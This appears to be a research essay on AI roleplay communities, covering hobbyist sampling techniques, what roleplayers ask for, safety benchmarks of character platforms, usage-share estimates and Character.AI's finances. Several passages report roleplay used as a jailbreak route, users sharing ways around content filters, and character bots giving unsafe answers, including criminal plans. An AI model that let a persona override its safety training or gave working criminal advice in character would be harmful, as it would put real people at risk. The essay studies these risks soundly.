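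Two later studies largely settle the disagreement. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Six of them lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on a multiple-choice exam as the temperature rose, mostly because their text became incoherent before they reached an answer. On these six, min-p and the other cut-off rules recovered most of the loss. On models that kept their accuracy, no rule improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0.

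Roush and colleagues, who include three of min-p's original authors, found much the same with models that fix software bugs. At a temperature of 1, a model solved 46% of the problems with either min-p or top-p. At 1.5, it solved 48% with min-p and none with top-p. A newer rule, top-nσ, performed better than min-p at even higher temperatures, so min-p may be a step towards a better rule.

The hobbyists had therefore found a real solution to a problem they had more often than other people. They like high temperatures because they want surprising stories, and they often use small models. The three temperatures in La Rosa's test happen to be the same three that Sphiratrioth offers, and all the models in the main comparison fit on a home graphics card. But La Rosa notes that the usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, where min-p makes little difference to most models. The option has spread widely,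 but many of the people who now have it may not need it. Schaeffer and colleagues make a related complaint about the revised adoption figures, which count everyone who uses a library that includes min-p, whether or not they switch it on.

### Longer contexts, reasoning and custom characters

Three other cases are often mentioned alongside min-p, but in none of them is it clear that anyone copied the hobbyists.

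The first Llama models could handle 2,048 tokens, which a long roleplay soon fills. By the usual account, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev extended this to about 8,000 in June 2023 while building SuperHOT, a roleplay model. A model tracks the order of its tokens with position numbers, and it breaks down when it meets numbers higher than any it saw in training. The solution was to squeeze the numbers into the familiar range:

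new position = old position × 2,048 / 8,192

The 8,000th token then gets position 2,000, which the model can handle after a little extra training. Researchers at Meta, apparently working independently, published the same idea in the same month as Position Interpolation and described SuperHOT as concurrent work. Longer contexts became a general need, as lead-user theory would predict, but a company watching the hobbyist would have learned about the technique only days or weeks early.

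The lead was much longer with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game whose players later fought its makers over a content filter. In 2020, some players reportedly noticed that characters were better at arithmetic if they explained their working step by step. This helps because each step becomes part of the context, so the model can use it to work out the next. Today's reasoning models depend on the same effect, which researchers at Google described in a January 2022 study and called chain-of-thought prompting.

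If that account is right, the players were about 18 months ahead. But they left behind forum posts and screenshots, which can show that somebody noticed the effect but not how reliable it was. There is also no clear evidence that Google's researchers got the idea from the players. Players reported many other things about the game that turned out to be coincidences or jokes, and a company reading the same forum in 2020 would have had to work out which post mattered.

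Custom chatbots are the weakest of the three examples. In November 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users build and share their own versions of it, called GPTs, each with a name, a picture and written instructions, all of which a character card also has. But the company Character.AI had offered user-made characters since 2022, before SillyTavern existed, and ordinary users were giving ChatGPT roles at about the same time. One of the datasets that Shen and colleagues used contains 166 prompts for roles such as English translator, storyteller and Linux terminal. Roleplayers were among many early users of the idea, so OpenAI could have got it from any of them or from none.

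Whether anyone copied the hobbyists matters less for a forecast than one might expect. If researchers independently reinvent a hobbyist's solution, the need for it probably extends beyond the hobby, and that is arguably better evidence than copying. Copying does affect how useful it is to follow the hobby, because a company gains from doing so only if it would otherwise have found the idea later.

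### Techniques that stayed in the hobby

DRY and XTC have spread less than min-p. Weidmann and colleagues list llama.cpp, ExLlamaV2 and text-generation-webui as programs that have adopted DRY, and all three are popular with people who run models on their own machines. For vLLM, which companies use to serve many customers at once, they report only that users have requested DRY. The listed adopters of XTC are the same three programs. The loops and clichés that these samplers fix also annoy other people who read a lot of AI writing, but companies can deal with both problems in training, and their customers would then not need a sampler for them.

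Some practices have lost support even among modders. SillyTavern offers many samplers, but Sphiratrioth's presets switch nearly all of them off, with the comment that min-p, temperature and DRY are "all you need in modern times". Other practices have hardly spread. Few people outside the hobby match templates by hand, write scripts to trim unfinished sentences, or want the model to play the hero while they run the game. Matching templates was always a chore, and many online services now do it automatically.

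One of the three hobbyist samplers described here has reached the standard libraries that companies use. Three samplers are too few to give a success rate, and these were more likely than most to spread, because each became popular enough for someone to write a paper about it.

Urban and von Hippel thought a product was less likely to have wide appeal if lead users disagreed about it. XTC is a useful test of this idea because modders disagree about it, yet the paid raters, who had no part in making it, mostly found stories generated with it more creative. If XTC or something like it reaches mainstream writing tools in the next few years, disagreement among modders will look like a poor predictor of limited appeal. If it remains a specialist setting, the raters' preference will seem less important than it does now.

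### Technique and content

This record gives some support to forecasts of technique based on what roleplayers do. Roleplayers hold very long conversations, notice repeated phrases and are free to experiment, so they run into some of a model's weaknesses before other users do. They found solutions at about the same time as professional researchers, or earlier, in min-p, longer contexts and step-by-step reasoning. A company could reasonably look at what roleplayers are trying to fix to predict which faults will annoy its customers next. It should expect most of their solutions not to spread, and it should test the promising ones itself, because the hobbyists' enthusiasm for min-p was a poor guide to how much it would help other users.

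The same record contains almost no evidence about what content people want. None of these techniques depends on what a story is about, and none of the cases was a test of whether a wider public came to want something that AI companies refuse to provide. Min-p works equally well on a bedtime story and on a scene that a provider forbids, and the adoption figures don't separate the two uses. Nguyen and colleagues considered whether generating text at high temperatures might weaken a model's safety training, but knew of no case in which it had.

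Forbidden content may not spread as easily as a sampler does. The maintainers of a software library have little reason to refuse a new sampler, because it adds only a few lines of code and does nothing unless someone turns it on. A company has many more reasons to refuse a request to allow explicit or violent fiction.

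## What do roleplayers ask for?

Roleplayers ask for romance far more than anything else. The best evidence is the study of Character.AI by Kieserman and colleagues, who collected the text that defines 5,761,412 characters made by 337,863 creators. They classified 2,468 of these descriptions in detail, 1,468 from the site's most popular characters in English and 1,000 from a random sample. They also read 2,078 posts from Reddit forums about the site.

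| Feature of the description | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

"Intimate" here covers husbands and boyfriends, but also a secret crush or a character who is merely charming and flirty, so the 63% figure doesn't measure demand for explicit scenes. Only 5% of the popular descriptions clearly ruled out romance, often because the character was a relative. The remaining 32% were ambiguous.

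Violence and abuse appear nearly twice as often among the popular characters as in the random sample. Players may therefore choose dark stories more often than creators write them. But popularity also depends on which characters a site displays prominently, and message counts give extra weight to people who chat for hours.

Most of these creators only fill in a form on a site that filters sexual content, and people who want explicit scenes have good reason to go elsewhere. The figures therefore probably understate how much roleplayers as a whole want adult fiction.

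### Too much sex, and too little

The Reddit posts contain complaints in both directions. Some people said that characters turned sexual or romantic without encouragement, even in stories about parents and children. One person complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal.

Complaints that the filter was too strict were far more common. Posters said that it blocked cuddling and kissing, cut replies off halfway, and had made the characters duller. Some asked for ways around it, and others showed off ways that had worked. Kieserman and colleagues did not count the complaints, so "far more common" is their impression from reading the posts. The site had also tightened its filters over the previous few years, so people who had lost something they liked had more reason to post than people who were content.

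Roleplayers who want looser filters and those who want stricter ones could both be asking for control over what happens in the story. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, found 2,355 Reddit posts about managing the limits of a conversation. One person wanted to know how to keep a story suitable for children. Another had tried to make a character mutilate someone and was disappointed when the site produced no reply. Making the filter looser or stricter for everyone would please one of them and annoy the other.

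The same study is the best attempt to measure why people use the characters. Ma and colleagues used a language model to label 22,374 posts from Character.AI's official Reddit forum, allowing several labels per post. The most common motive was social fulfilment, meaning friendship, family or romance that the person may lack in real life.

| Motive | Posts | Share given in the paper |
|---|---|---|
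| Social fulfilment | 2,997 | 36% |
| Managing emotions | 2,387 | 29% |
| Immersive fan work | 1,701 | 20% |
| Help with creative work | 1,696 | 20% |
| "Violence play" | 1,254 | 15% |

The paper describes these percentages as shares of all stated motives. But its percentages for unrelated subjects, such as how well characters should remember a plot, imply the same base of about 8,360 posts, which is more likely to be the number of posts that mentioned any subject in the study. In a check on 400 posts, the language model also applied 134 motive labels, while the researchers applied 86. The order of the motives is probably more reliable than the exact shares.

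Fan work is a large part of roleplay activity. Lee and Joseph linked 25.5% of Character.AI greetings to a known fictional world or celebrity under a strict rule, and 53.8% under a loose one. They concluded that the significant majority of the site appears to be fairly harmless fan fiction.

### Villains and violence

Violence or abuse appears in 22% of popular descriptions, though a good deal of it would be unremarkable on television. Kieserman and colleagues counted yelling, a gangster's job, and a boyfriend who would kill to protect the user, and they noted that the language was not overly graphic. Some descriptions are darker, such as a partner who slaps the user in a rage or a warlord who burned down the user's village.

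In most of these stories, the user is the one in danger. Kieserman and colleagues found that violence came more often from the character than from the user. Lee and Joseph had two students read samples of greetings, and the students rated the user as less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%. Playing the captive in a kidnapping story is not clear evidence that someone is practising to be a kidnapper.

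Both studies point out that romance novels have used the same plots for years. Lee and Joseph found a popular type of story in which the user has to win the love of a cold or toxic man, and another about arranged marriages to mafia bosses and princes. But the most popular romantic plot was about a shy crush at school.

Some players want to play the violent character. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) analysed 4,172 introductions posted on Character.AI's official Discord server, half of them by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They then examined 148 posts in which under-18s described their characters or asked for changes to the site.

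The young users wrote stories, sought comfort, and broke rules for fun. One complained that characters written as villains "suddenly have morals" and refuse to murder anyone. Others wanted gore, or permission to describe scars and wounds. They also complained that the filter interrupted scenes with punches, vomiting, or a dragon attacking a village, which would be acceptable in the games and cartoons they already liked.

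Blake and colleagues suggest that these highly engaged teenagers act as lead users. The teenagers are inventive, and 59% of the under-18s had made at least one character. But the study did not follow ordinary users to see whether they later wanted the same things. An official server is also a poor place to study sexual roleplay. Blake and colleagues saw few mentions of boyfriend or girlfriend characters, and suggest that stigma or a wish for privacy may have kept people quiet.

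### From a fictional wish to a real one

A person who asks for a convincing villain may only want a good story. If the villain keeps apologising, the hero has nothing to overcome. Much of the violence in these studies also appeals to users only because it isn't real. A player in Ma and colleagues' data responded to a menacing character by turning his blood into dishwasher liquid. One user in Blake and colleagues' study enjoyed playing a mass murderer who is then sentenced to life in prison and dies. An older user said their childhood stories full of torture had meant nothing.

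These are people's own accounts, and someone with a real wish to hurt others might say the same. Violent stories may also attract a higher proportion of dangerous people, but even if they do, that would reveal very little about a typical player.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 100 of a site's million users are dangerous, and that 60% of them choose violent characters, compared with 20% of everyone else. That makes 60 dangerous people and 199,980 harmless ones:

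P(dangerous | violent character) = 60 / (60 + 199,980) ≈ 0.03%

In this example, dangerous users are three times as likely as other users to choose a violent character, but only about one in 3,300 people who choose one is dangerous. An analyst who treated every violent story as a sign of violent intent would almost always be wrong.

Another weakness of descriptions as evidence is that they show what a creator intended, and the conversation may go elsewhere. Kieserman and colleagues checked whether the site passes the descriptions on to its model. They made 40 copies of one character and wrote its age, 21, in a different part of the form for each group of ten. When asked how old they were, 39 copies gave the right answer and one refused, so what creators write does reach the model. But when the researchers gave each of another 50 copies conflicting ages, some answered with an age that appeared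 nowhere in the form.

Actual conversations can depart from the character's description. Users in Blake and colleagues' study described characters such as murderers who would not kill, a wheelchair user who got up and ran, and relatives who kept trying to start a romance. A description of a cruel character may therefore lead to a tame conversation, or a description of a wholesome character to an unpleasant one that nobody asked for.

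Whether people want in real life what they ask for in fiction matters more for some kinds of content than others. A company deciding whether to allow explicit or violent stories involving adults can measure demand for the stories themselves without knowing what people want in real life. Material that sexualises children is unacceptable even if its author would never harm a child. The distinction is crucial for criminal instructions, because a story about a bomb-maker needs only plausible directions, not the working ones a real bomb-maker would need.

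### Comfort, dependence and self-harm

Roleplayers ask for comfort, and few ask for a character that will harm them. The harm may come from getting a great deal of comfort. Posters in Kieserman and colleagues' study described skipping classes to chat, and some shared screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day. One had averaged almost seven hours a day, hoping to cure their loneliness, and ended up lonelier. Others were grateful, including one who said the site had helped them move away from more harmful addictions.

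The researchers found 830 posts on this subject partly by searching for the word "addict", so the number doesn't show how common the problem is. Ma and colleagues' count is not much better. Their language model labelled 4,432 posts as emotional attachment, but when they checked its labels for emotions in general, it had applied 74 where they had applied 33.

This kind of harm is hard to separate from the demand. Many lonely people would ask for a character that is always available, always kind and never bored, and those qualities could also make it difficult to stop talking to it. Users' complaints may therefore push a company towards a more harmful product, even though none of them want to be harmed.

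A much smaller group asks for harm directly. *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025) investigated harmful characters for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. According to Graphika's summary, eating-disorder and self-harm communities were early adopters of chatbots, which they used as "anorexia coaches" and "self-harm buddies". Lee and Joseph found a different use, stories in which someone discovers the user self-harming and comforts them, but a keyword filter might block both.

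Pro-anorexia groups existed long before language models, according to CyberScoop, a news site that covered the research. So although the people who build anorexia coaches look like lead users by the usual proxies, their arrival shows that people with an old and dangerous interest have found a new tool. It isn't evidence that the interest is spreading to other people.

### Children and real people

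Graphika's study also has the largest count of characters that sexualise children. CyberScoop reports that the study found at least 10,000 chatbots whose creators openly advertised them as sexualised minors, but in Graphika's own summary the figure of over 10,000 also includes other harmful roleplay. Chub had the most, with more than 7,000 characters labelled as sexualised girls. Hateful and violent extremist characters were much rarer, averaging about 50 per platform among tens of thousands of others.

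It is hard to say what share of roleplay these 10,000 characters represent. The number is tiny next to the 18 million or so characters on Character.AI alone, but Chub is a much smaller site, so the share there must be far higher. The number of characters is also a poor guide to the number of people involved. The ten most-followed creators in Lee and Joseph's data had made between 100 and 700 characters each, so 100 or fewer equally busy people could have written all 10,000, but it is also possible that each character had a different author and thousands of readers.

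Earlier counts don't establish a trend either. Krebs on Security (2024) quotes a January 2024 Fortune report of more than 500 such scenarios on Chub. The later figure might reflect rapid growth, a more thorough search, or both. Krebs on Security also reports that until the autumn of 2024 Chub had a category called "NSFL", or "Not Safe for Life", for content disturbing enough to be emotionally scarring. Chub probably wouldn't have kept this category if nobody used it.

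The security company UpGuard found evidence of what people do in private by searching for servers that their owners had left open to the internet by mistake. The servers ran llama.cpp, a program many hobbyists use to run models at home. According to WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025), UpGuard found around 400 exposed AI systems in March 2025. Of these, 117 IP addresses were leaking the text that users had typed.

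Two of the 117 were producing sexual roleplay about child characters. Some of the scenarios involved fictional children aged 7 to 12 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1020*). The data covered 24 hours (Kost, 2025, *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies*).

Two out of 117 is 1.7%, but this is a share of leaking machines, not of roleplayers. One machine may serve a single person or a whole website, and some of the others may have had nothing to do with roleplay. People who leave a server open are also not a random sample of hobbyists. The finding shows that some people use open-weight models for this purpose, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

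Many young characters on Character.AI have a more innocent explanation, since the site accepted users from the age of 13 when Kieserman and colleagues collected their data. Only 23% of popular descriptions and 16% of random ones stated an age. Of those, 21% of the popular descriptions and 28% of the random ones included a character aged 13 to 17, and another 4% in each group included one under 13. That is about 6% of all popular descriptions and 5% of all random ones. Later in the paper, Kieserman and colleagues call an "overwhelming majority" of the site's characters underage, which doesn't fit these numbers.

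Kieserman and colleagues found characters written for a romance between an adult and a minor, but they did not publish a count. They worry that adults could use such characters to rehearse exploitation under the guise of fiction. Teenagers on the Discord server complained that adult characters made advances to the teenagers' own underage characters. One described a foster father who did this when the player's 16-year-old character came to him for comfort. A count of sexual conversations involving young characters would include scenes like this, which the player did not want.

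Users favour some limits. In March 2025, members of the same server ran a poll on the youngest age at which someone should use Character.AI unsupervised. About 4,000 people answered, and 56.9% chose 17.

Roleplay about real people is common, though much of it may be harmless. Lee and Joseph counted about 2.2 billion chats with characters based on internet celebrities, athletes and K-pop singers, roughly a tenth of all chats with characters from known fictional worlds or celebrity fandoms. They did not measure how many of these chats were sexual. One popular character in Kieserman and colleagues' sample portrays a real singer as the user's flirtatious boss and had received 25 million messages.

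Some chatbot characters imitate real murderers. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, reports that thousands of people have chatted with characters modelled on serial killers and school shooters, though it describes radicalisation by chatbot as rare. Futurism found in March 2026 that Character.AI was still hosting characters based on mass shooters. People may start these chats out of morbid curiosity, out of admiration or as a joke in bad taste, and the number of chats doesn't show which.

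### What platforms will produce

Many character sites will generate dangerous material for anyone who asks. Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested 16 of them in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, using 5,000 questions from a standard safety test. On each site they chose 100 popular characters and 100 others at random, and gave each character 50 questions. A separate model rated every answer from 1 to 5, and they counted 3 or more as unsafe.

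On average, the sites gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, with individual sites ranging from about 39% to 80%. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7%. For questions about illegal activities, such as a request for a detailed plan to commit a crime, the typical site gave an unsafe answer about 80% of the time.

These numbers measure what the sites supply. The researchers chose the questions, and the test doesn't show whether users ask similar ones.

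Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 sites, a result that does seem to involve demand. The difference was statistically significant on eight of those sites. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give companies a reason to avoid such measures.

But users may like unsafe characters for the drama rather than for the unsafe answers. Villains, criminals and cruel personalities were among the least safe characters in the study, and they also make good drama. A player might choose a crime boss because he is exciting and never ask about fraud, even if that character is more likely to explain how to commit it. Popularity would then correlate with unsafe answers even if nobody wanted them.

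If this is right, sites could remove much of the danger while taking little away from their users. A crime boss could still threaten, scheme and lie within the story, but would give no working advice on crime. Wei and colleagues say that people may expect a criminal character to be offensive, but that real criminal advice is a greater concern. Their test can't show whether players would notice the difference. A site could find out by removing only the practical advice for some users and seeing whether they chatted less.

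### Does anyone want working instructions?

Nobody seems to have measured how many roleplayers want criminal instructions they could use outside the story. Wanting such instructions is not among the five motives Ma and colleagues identified, or the main uses that the other Character.AI studies describe. That is a little reassuring, but these studies would probably have missed a rare request. Ma and colleagues derived their categories from 400 sampled posts. If one post in 1,000 mentioned wanting real criminal help, a sample of 400 would contain no examples about two-thirds of the time (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). People with criminal plans also have reason not to discuss them on a public forum.

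Security researchers connect roleplay with crime for a different reason. Wei and colleagues note that asking a model to play a part is a well-known way to get it to ignore its safety training. Someone who wants a dangerous recipe may invent a character to ask for it, then drop the character once the model answers. This would appear in a log as roleplay, even though the person might never have taken part in the hobby.

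Anyone who wants such help may not need roleplay. Futurism reports on tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which people posed as users planning violent attacks. Nine out of ten mainstream chatbots, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, failed to reliably discourage them. Because the testers were pretending, this too is evidence about what chatbots will provide, not what users want. But it suggests that roleplay communities are not the only place, or even the most likely one, to look for people with real plans.

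Demand for usable instructions among roleplayers is probably very small compared with demand for romance. Stories rarely need such instructions, and every study of what players want has found plenty of other motives. But this judgement is based on indirect evidence, and even a few people could matter if the instructions were for a serious weapon.

Private conversations would provide better evidence than public posts, because they show whether people accept invented details or press for real ones. A novelist may be happy with an invented poison, but someone who rejects it, stops writing as a character and keeps asking whether the method would really work probably wants something other than a story. Researchers could count how often that happens among all the conversations in which characters discuss a crime, but no such count appears to be public.

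## How common is the same demand among ordinary users?

Published estimates of how much people use language models for roleplay range from under half of one per cent to more than half.

The highest figure for text comes from OpenRouter, which passes requests to the hosts of many models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and found that roleplay made up about 52% of what open-weight models handled. The lowest figures come from two AI companies' studies of their own chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) put games and roleplay at 0.4% of messages. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) put companionship and roleplay together at under 0.5% of conversations. In June 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that sexual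 uses accounted for well over half of the traffic on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

| Source | Finding | Share of what | Whose use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Roleplay, about 52% | Tokens on open-weight models | OpenRouter customers who agreed to share data |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Games and roleplay, 0.4% | Messages | Adults with personal ChatGPT accounts |
| Anthropic | Companionship and roleplay, under 0.5% | Conversations | Claude users on free and Pro plans |
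| The Information | Sexual uses, "well over half" | "Traffic", undefined | Grok users, as two employees estimated |

All four could be roughly right, because they count different things among different people.

### Inside the OpenRouter figure

Aubakirova and colleagues worked from category totals and never saw any conversations. OpenRouter runs a Google text classifier on a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, taken from customers who share anonymised data in return for a discount. The researchers grouped the classifier's labels into broad categories, such as roleplay and programming. The labels go back only to May 2025, and most of the analysis leaves out text that fitted no category.

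The 52% also applies only to open-weight models, which handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so open-weight roleplay was about 17% of all tokens. Proprietary models handled 42% of roleplay in the most recent weeks of the study. Open-weight models handled the other 58%, so roleplay as a whole was about 0.17 / 0.58 ≈ 30% of OpenRouter's traffic. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different weeks.

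Nearly 60% of the roleplay tokens were labelled as role-playing games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content. If the labels are accurate, adult roleplay would be about 5% of all OpenRouter tokens, but the adult label doesn't separate legal adult fiction from anything worse.

But the adult figure is uncertain, because the classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. A front end usually puts its general instructions and the character's description at the top, so the classifier may read only those and miss the scene. It could classify a love story that turned explicit after an hour as a role-playing game, or a chaste story as adult because the preset opened by permitting explicit material. Aubakirova and colleagues also treat adult content inconsistently, as part of roleplay in the PDF of the study and as a separate category in the web version.

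The researchers work for OpenRouter and for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in it. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) notes that a16z also led a $150 million funding round for Character.AI in 2023. OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models, so it gains if readers conclude that no single model is enough. This gives little reason to doubt the token counts, which come from routine records, but more reason to doubt the study's description of OpenRouter as a "representative" view of how people use language models. OpenRouter's data includes a great deal of traffic from JanitorAI and SillyTavern, but none from people who open ChatGPT to ask for a recipe.

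### The same people, counted four ways

Suppose 1,000 people use chatbots every day. Twenty of them roleplay and use 100,000 tokens each, and the other 980 use 2,000 tokens each. The roleplayers use 2 million tokens and everyone else uses 1.96 million, so 2% of the people produce about half the traffic.

It doesn't take an obsessive to use 100,000 tokens in a day. Suppose each exchange, meaning one message and its reply, adds 200 tokens to a story. Because the front end resends the story so far, the first exchange uses 200 tokens, the second 400, and so on. After n exchanges the total is

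200 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 100n(n + 1)

After 31 exchanges, this totals 99,200 tokens, although the finished story is 6,200 tokens long. Suppose the other 980 people each ask ten unrelated questions, and each question and its answer take 200 tokens together.

| What a study counts | Roleplay | Everything else | Roleplay's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20 | 9,800 | 0.2% |
| People | 20 | 980 | 2% |
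| Messages | 620 | 9,800 | 6% |
| Tokens | 2.0 million | 1.96 million | 51% |

Anthropic counted conversations, Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, and Aubakirova and colleagues counted tokens. If all three had studied these 1,000 people, they would have reported 0.2% of conversations, 6% of messages and 51% of tokens.

The example fits users of an ordinary chatbot better than it fits OpenRouter's customers. Many of those customers are programmers, whose requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, and programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. If a typical programmer there uses more tokens than a typical roleplayer, roleplayers are a larger share of the customers than of the tokens. Without a count of people by type of use, we can't tell from the 52% whether roleplayers are a small minority or a majority.

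### People go where they can get it

Differences in counting can't explain the whole gap. ChatGPT's share of messages is still far below the 6% in the example, probably in part because keen roleplayers use other services.

In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. If 0.4% of those messages were games and roleplay, users sent roughly 10 million of them a day. Character.AI, with perhaps 20 million monthly users, was handling over a billion queries a day by early 2026, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. One message may trigger several queries, and Sacra is an investment research firm repeating what the company and its suppliers said, but the difference is still about a hundredfold. Most roleplay seems to happen on sites built for it, where a study of a general assistant would not find it.

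OpenRouter's data show the same sorting within a single marketplace. Programming and technology make up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models there, and roleplay makes up a very small share. For models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, roleplay, casual chat and other entertainment often make up more than two-thirds of use. Anthropic's traffic alone would therefore wrongly suggest that OpenRouter's customers had almost no interest in roleplay.

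Refusals are probably part of the reason roleplayers use open-weight models. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models attract roleplayers because content filters restrict them less and because developers have trained some of them for dialogue. Proprietary models' share of roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. Price could also explain some of that decline, since roleplay on OpenRouter clusters among the cheaper models, and the study didn't test one explanation against the other.

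A company's own logs may understate the demand that its rules suppress. Anthropic found romantic or sexual roleplay in fewer than 0.1% of Claude conversations, and acknowledged that it trains Claude to discourage such exchanges. It also excluded requests to write stories, and counted roleplay only when the user had sent at least four messages. Someone who asked for a love scene, was refused and left would therefore not be counted, nor would someone who expected a refusal and never asked.

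The ChatGPT study has a similar limitation. It counted fiction writing (1.4% of messages) separately from games and roleplay, so the fiction category may include some interactive stories. It also excluded users who said they were under 18, an age group that had been important to Character.AI.

Grok has the opposite bias. Gruber (2026) quotes the original report, by Grace Kay and Theo Wayt, which relied on estimates from two recent xAI employees. Their figure of "well over half" of traffic combined pornographic images and videos, adult roleplay chats and other sexual activity, so it doesn't show how much of Grok's use was text, let alone roleplay. "Traffic" could also mean requests, users or computing. If it meant computing, a fairly small number of videos could account for much of it.

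According to the report, much of Grok's consumer demand came from its looser content rules. People who want pornography have a reason to choose Grok over a chatbot that refuses to make it, so its mix of requests is weak evidence of what users of other chatbots would ask for. According to Herald Corp, even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests for pornographic or nude imagery, apparently because it was cheaper than the general model. Roleplay modders similarly find the cheapest way to get what they want.

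None of the four sources measures what ordinary users would do if their current chatbot became more permissive. A company could find out by relaxing one rule, such as the one against explicit fiction, for a random group of adults and comparing their use with everyone else's. Counting only the people who kept requesting the newly allowed content after the first week or two would help separate lasting demand from curiosity.

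### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people whatever chatbot they use, and they count people instead of tokens, but their questions tend to be broad.

*AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) brings together several surveys. In a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 73% said they had used an AI companion, and just over half used one at least a few times a month. The most common reason, given by 30%, was that it was entertaining. In a survey of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17, a quarter said they used chatbots for fun or escapism, including games and roleplay.

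The 73% figure is hard to reconcile with the number of minors known to use Character.AI. There are roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, so the figure implies that about 15 million have tried an AI companion. Yet state attorneys general counted only 2.1 million American Character.AI accounts belonging to minors. Some teenagers will have lied about their age, and others use different apps. But many of those surveyed may also have been thinking of one brief experiment, or of a general chatbot they had treated as a friend.

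Among adults, survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked 2,028 UK residents about using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, and 33% had done so in the past year. According to the institute's report, only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The figure for the past year is therefore about eight times the figure for daily use.

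Romance has had less attention. *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, found that 19% of American adults had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. Among young adults, 31% of men and 23% of women had done so. These figures also include anyone who had ever tried it, and they don't show whether the chats were explicit, whether people liked them, or whether they went back.

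My guess is that 2 to 10% of adults who use chatbots roleplay or talk to a companion regularly. The British figures for weekly and daily use fall inside that range, but they include people who want emotional support, not fiction, and may miss people who play adventure stories and wouldn't call that social. The share who regularly want explicit material must be smaller, and no survey here helps estimate demand for violent fiction or criminal instructions.

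Even the low end of that range would be many millions of people. So this demand is much less unusual than the need for curved circuit boards, but it is still far from something most users want from a chatbot every week.

Users vary a lot between products. Kommers and Holtzman cite an August 2025 estimate that about 53% of Character.AI's users were under 25. JanitorAI, where people read and write stories, estimates that its users are mainly women. On Grok, which also makes images and videos, 82% of weekly users over a six-month period were men, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia published in Big Technology. Claude's users were 77.8% male in the same data, which suggests that a male audience doesn't by itself produce sexual traffic.

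People may also become more interested in using AI for entertainment as they get used to it. Kommers and Holtzman describe a study in which active users received daily prompts for five weeks to use an AI system. Their motivation to use it for practical purposes rose by about 20% and levelled off after the first week, while their motivation to use it for entertainment kept rising for longer and levelled off at around 30%. This slightly supports the view that roleplayers are ahead of a trend, but entertainment includes far more than roleplay, and the study was short.

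### Does the demand pay?

Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices between January and March 2026, over twelve times what they earned in the same months of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). But Character.AI, which had one of the largest audiences, filed for bankruptcy that October.

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described the company's finances in a court declaration. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the main figures, taken from Koebler's reporting. The figures below are monthly amounts, with the totals for January to August 2026 divided by eight.

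| Item | $ million a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue, best month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Even in its best month, Character.AI's revenue was less than its average monthly computing bill for 2026, which excludes staff and legal costs.

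Few of Character.AI's users paid. A subscription cost $9.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's 2025 article *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. At that price, $2.8 million a month would come from about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of the 20 million monthly users it had in February 2025. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. These helped, and revenue in its best month was equivalent to about $64 million a year, more than the $50 million it had hoped to reach by the end of 2025.

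Lawsuits made things worse, but they don't seem to have been decisive. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without giving amounts. A monthly loss of $9 million on revenue of $5.3 million would mean spending of $14.3 million a month. Computing and pay took about $9.5 million of that, leaving at most about $5 million for everything else, including lawyers. Revenue was probably below its peak, which would lower that maximum. A large one-off settlement might not show up in a monthly figure, but Koebler reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

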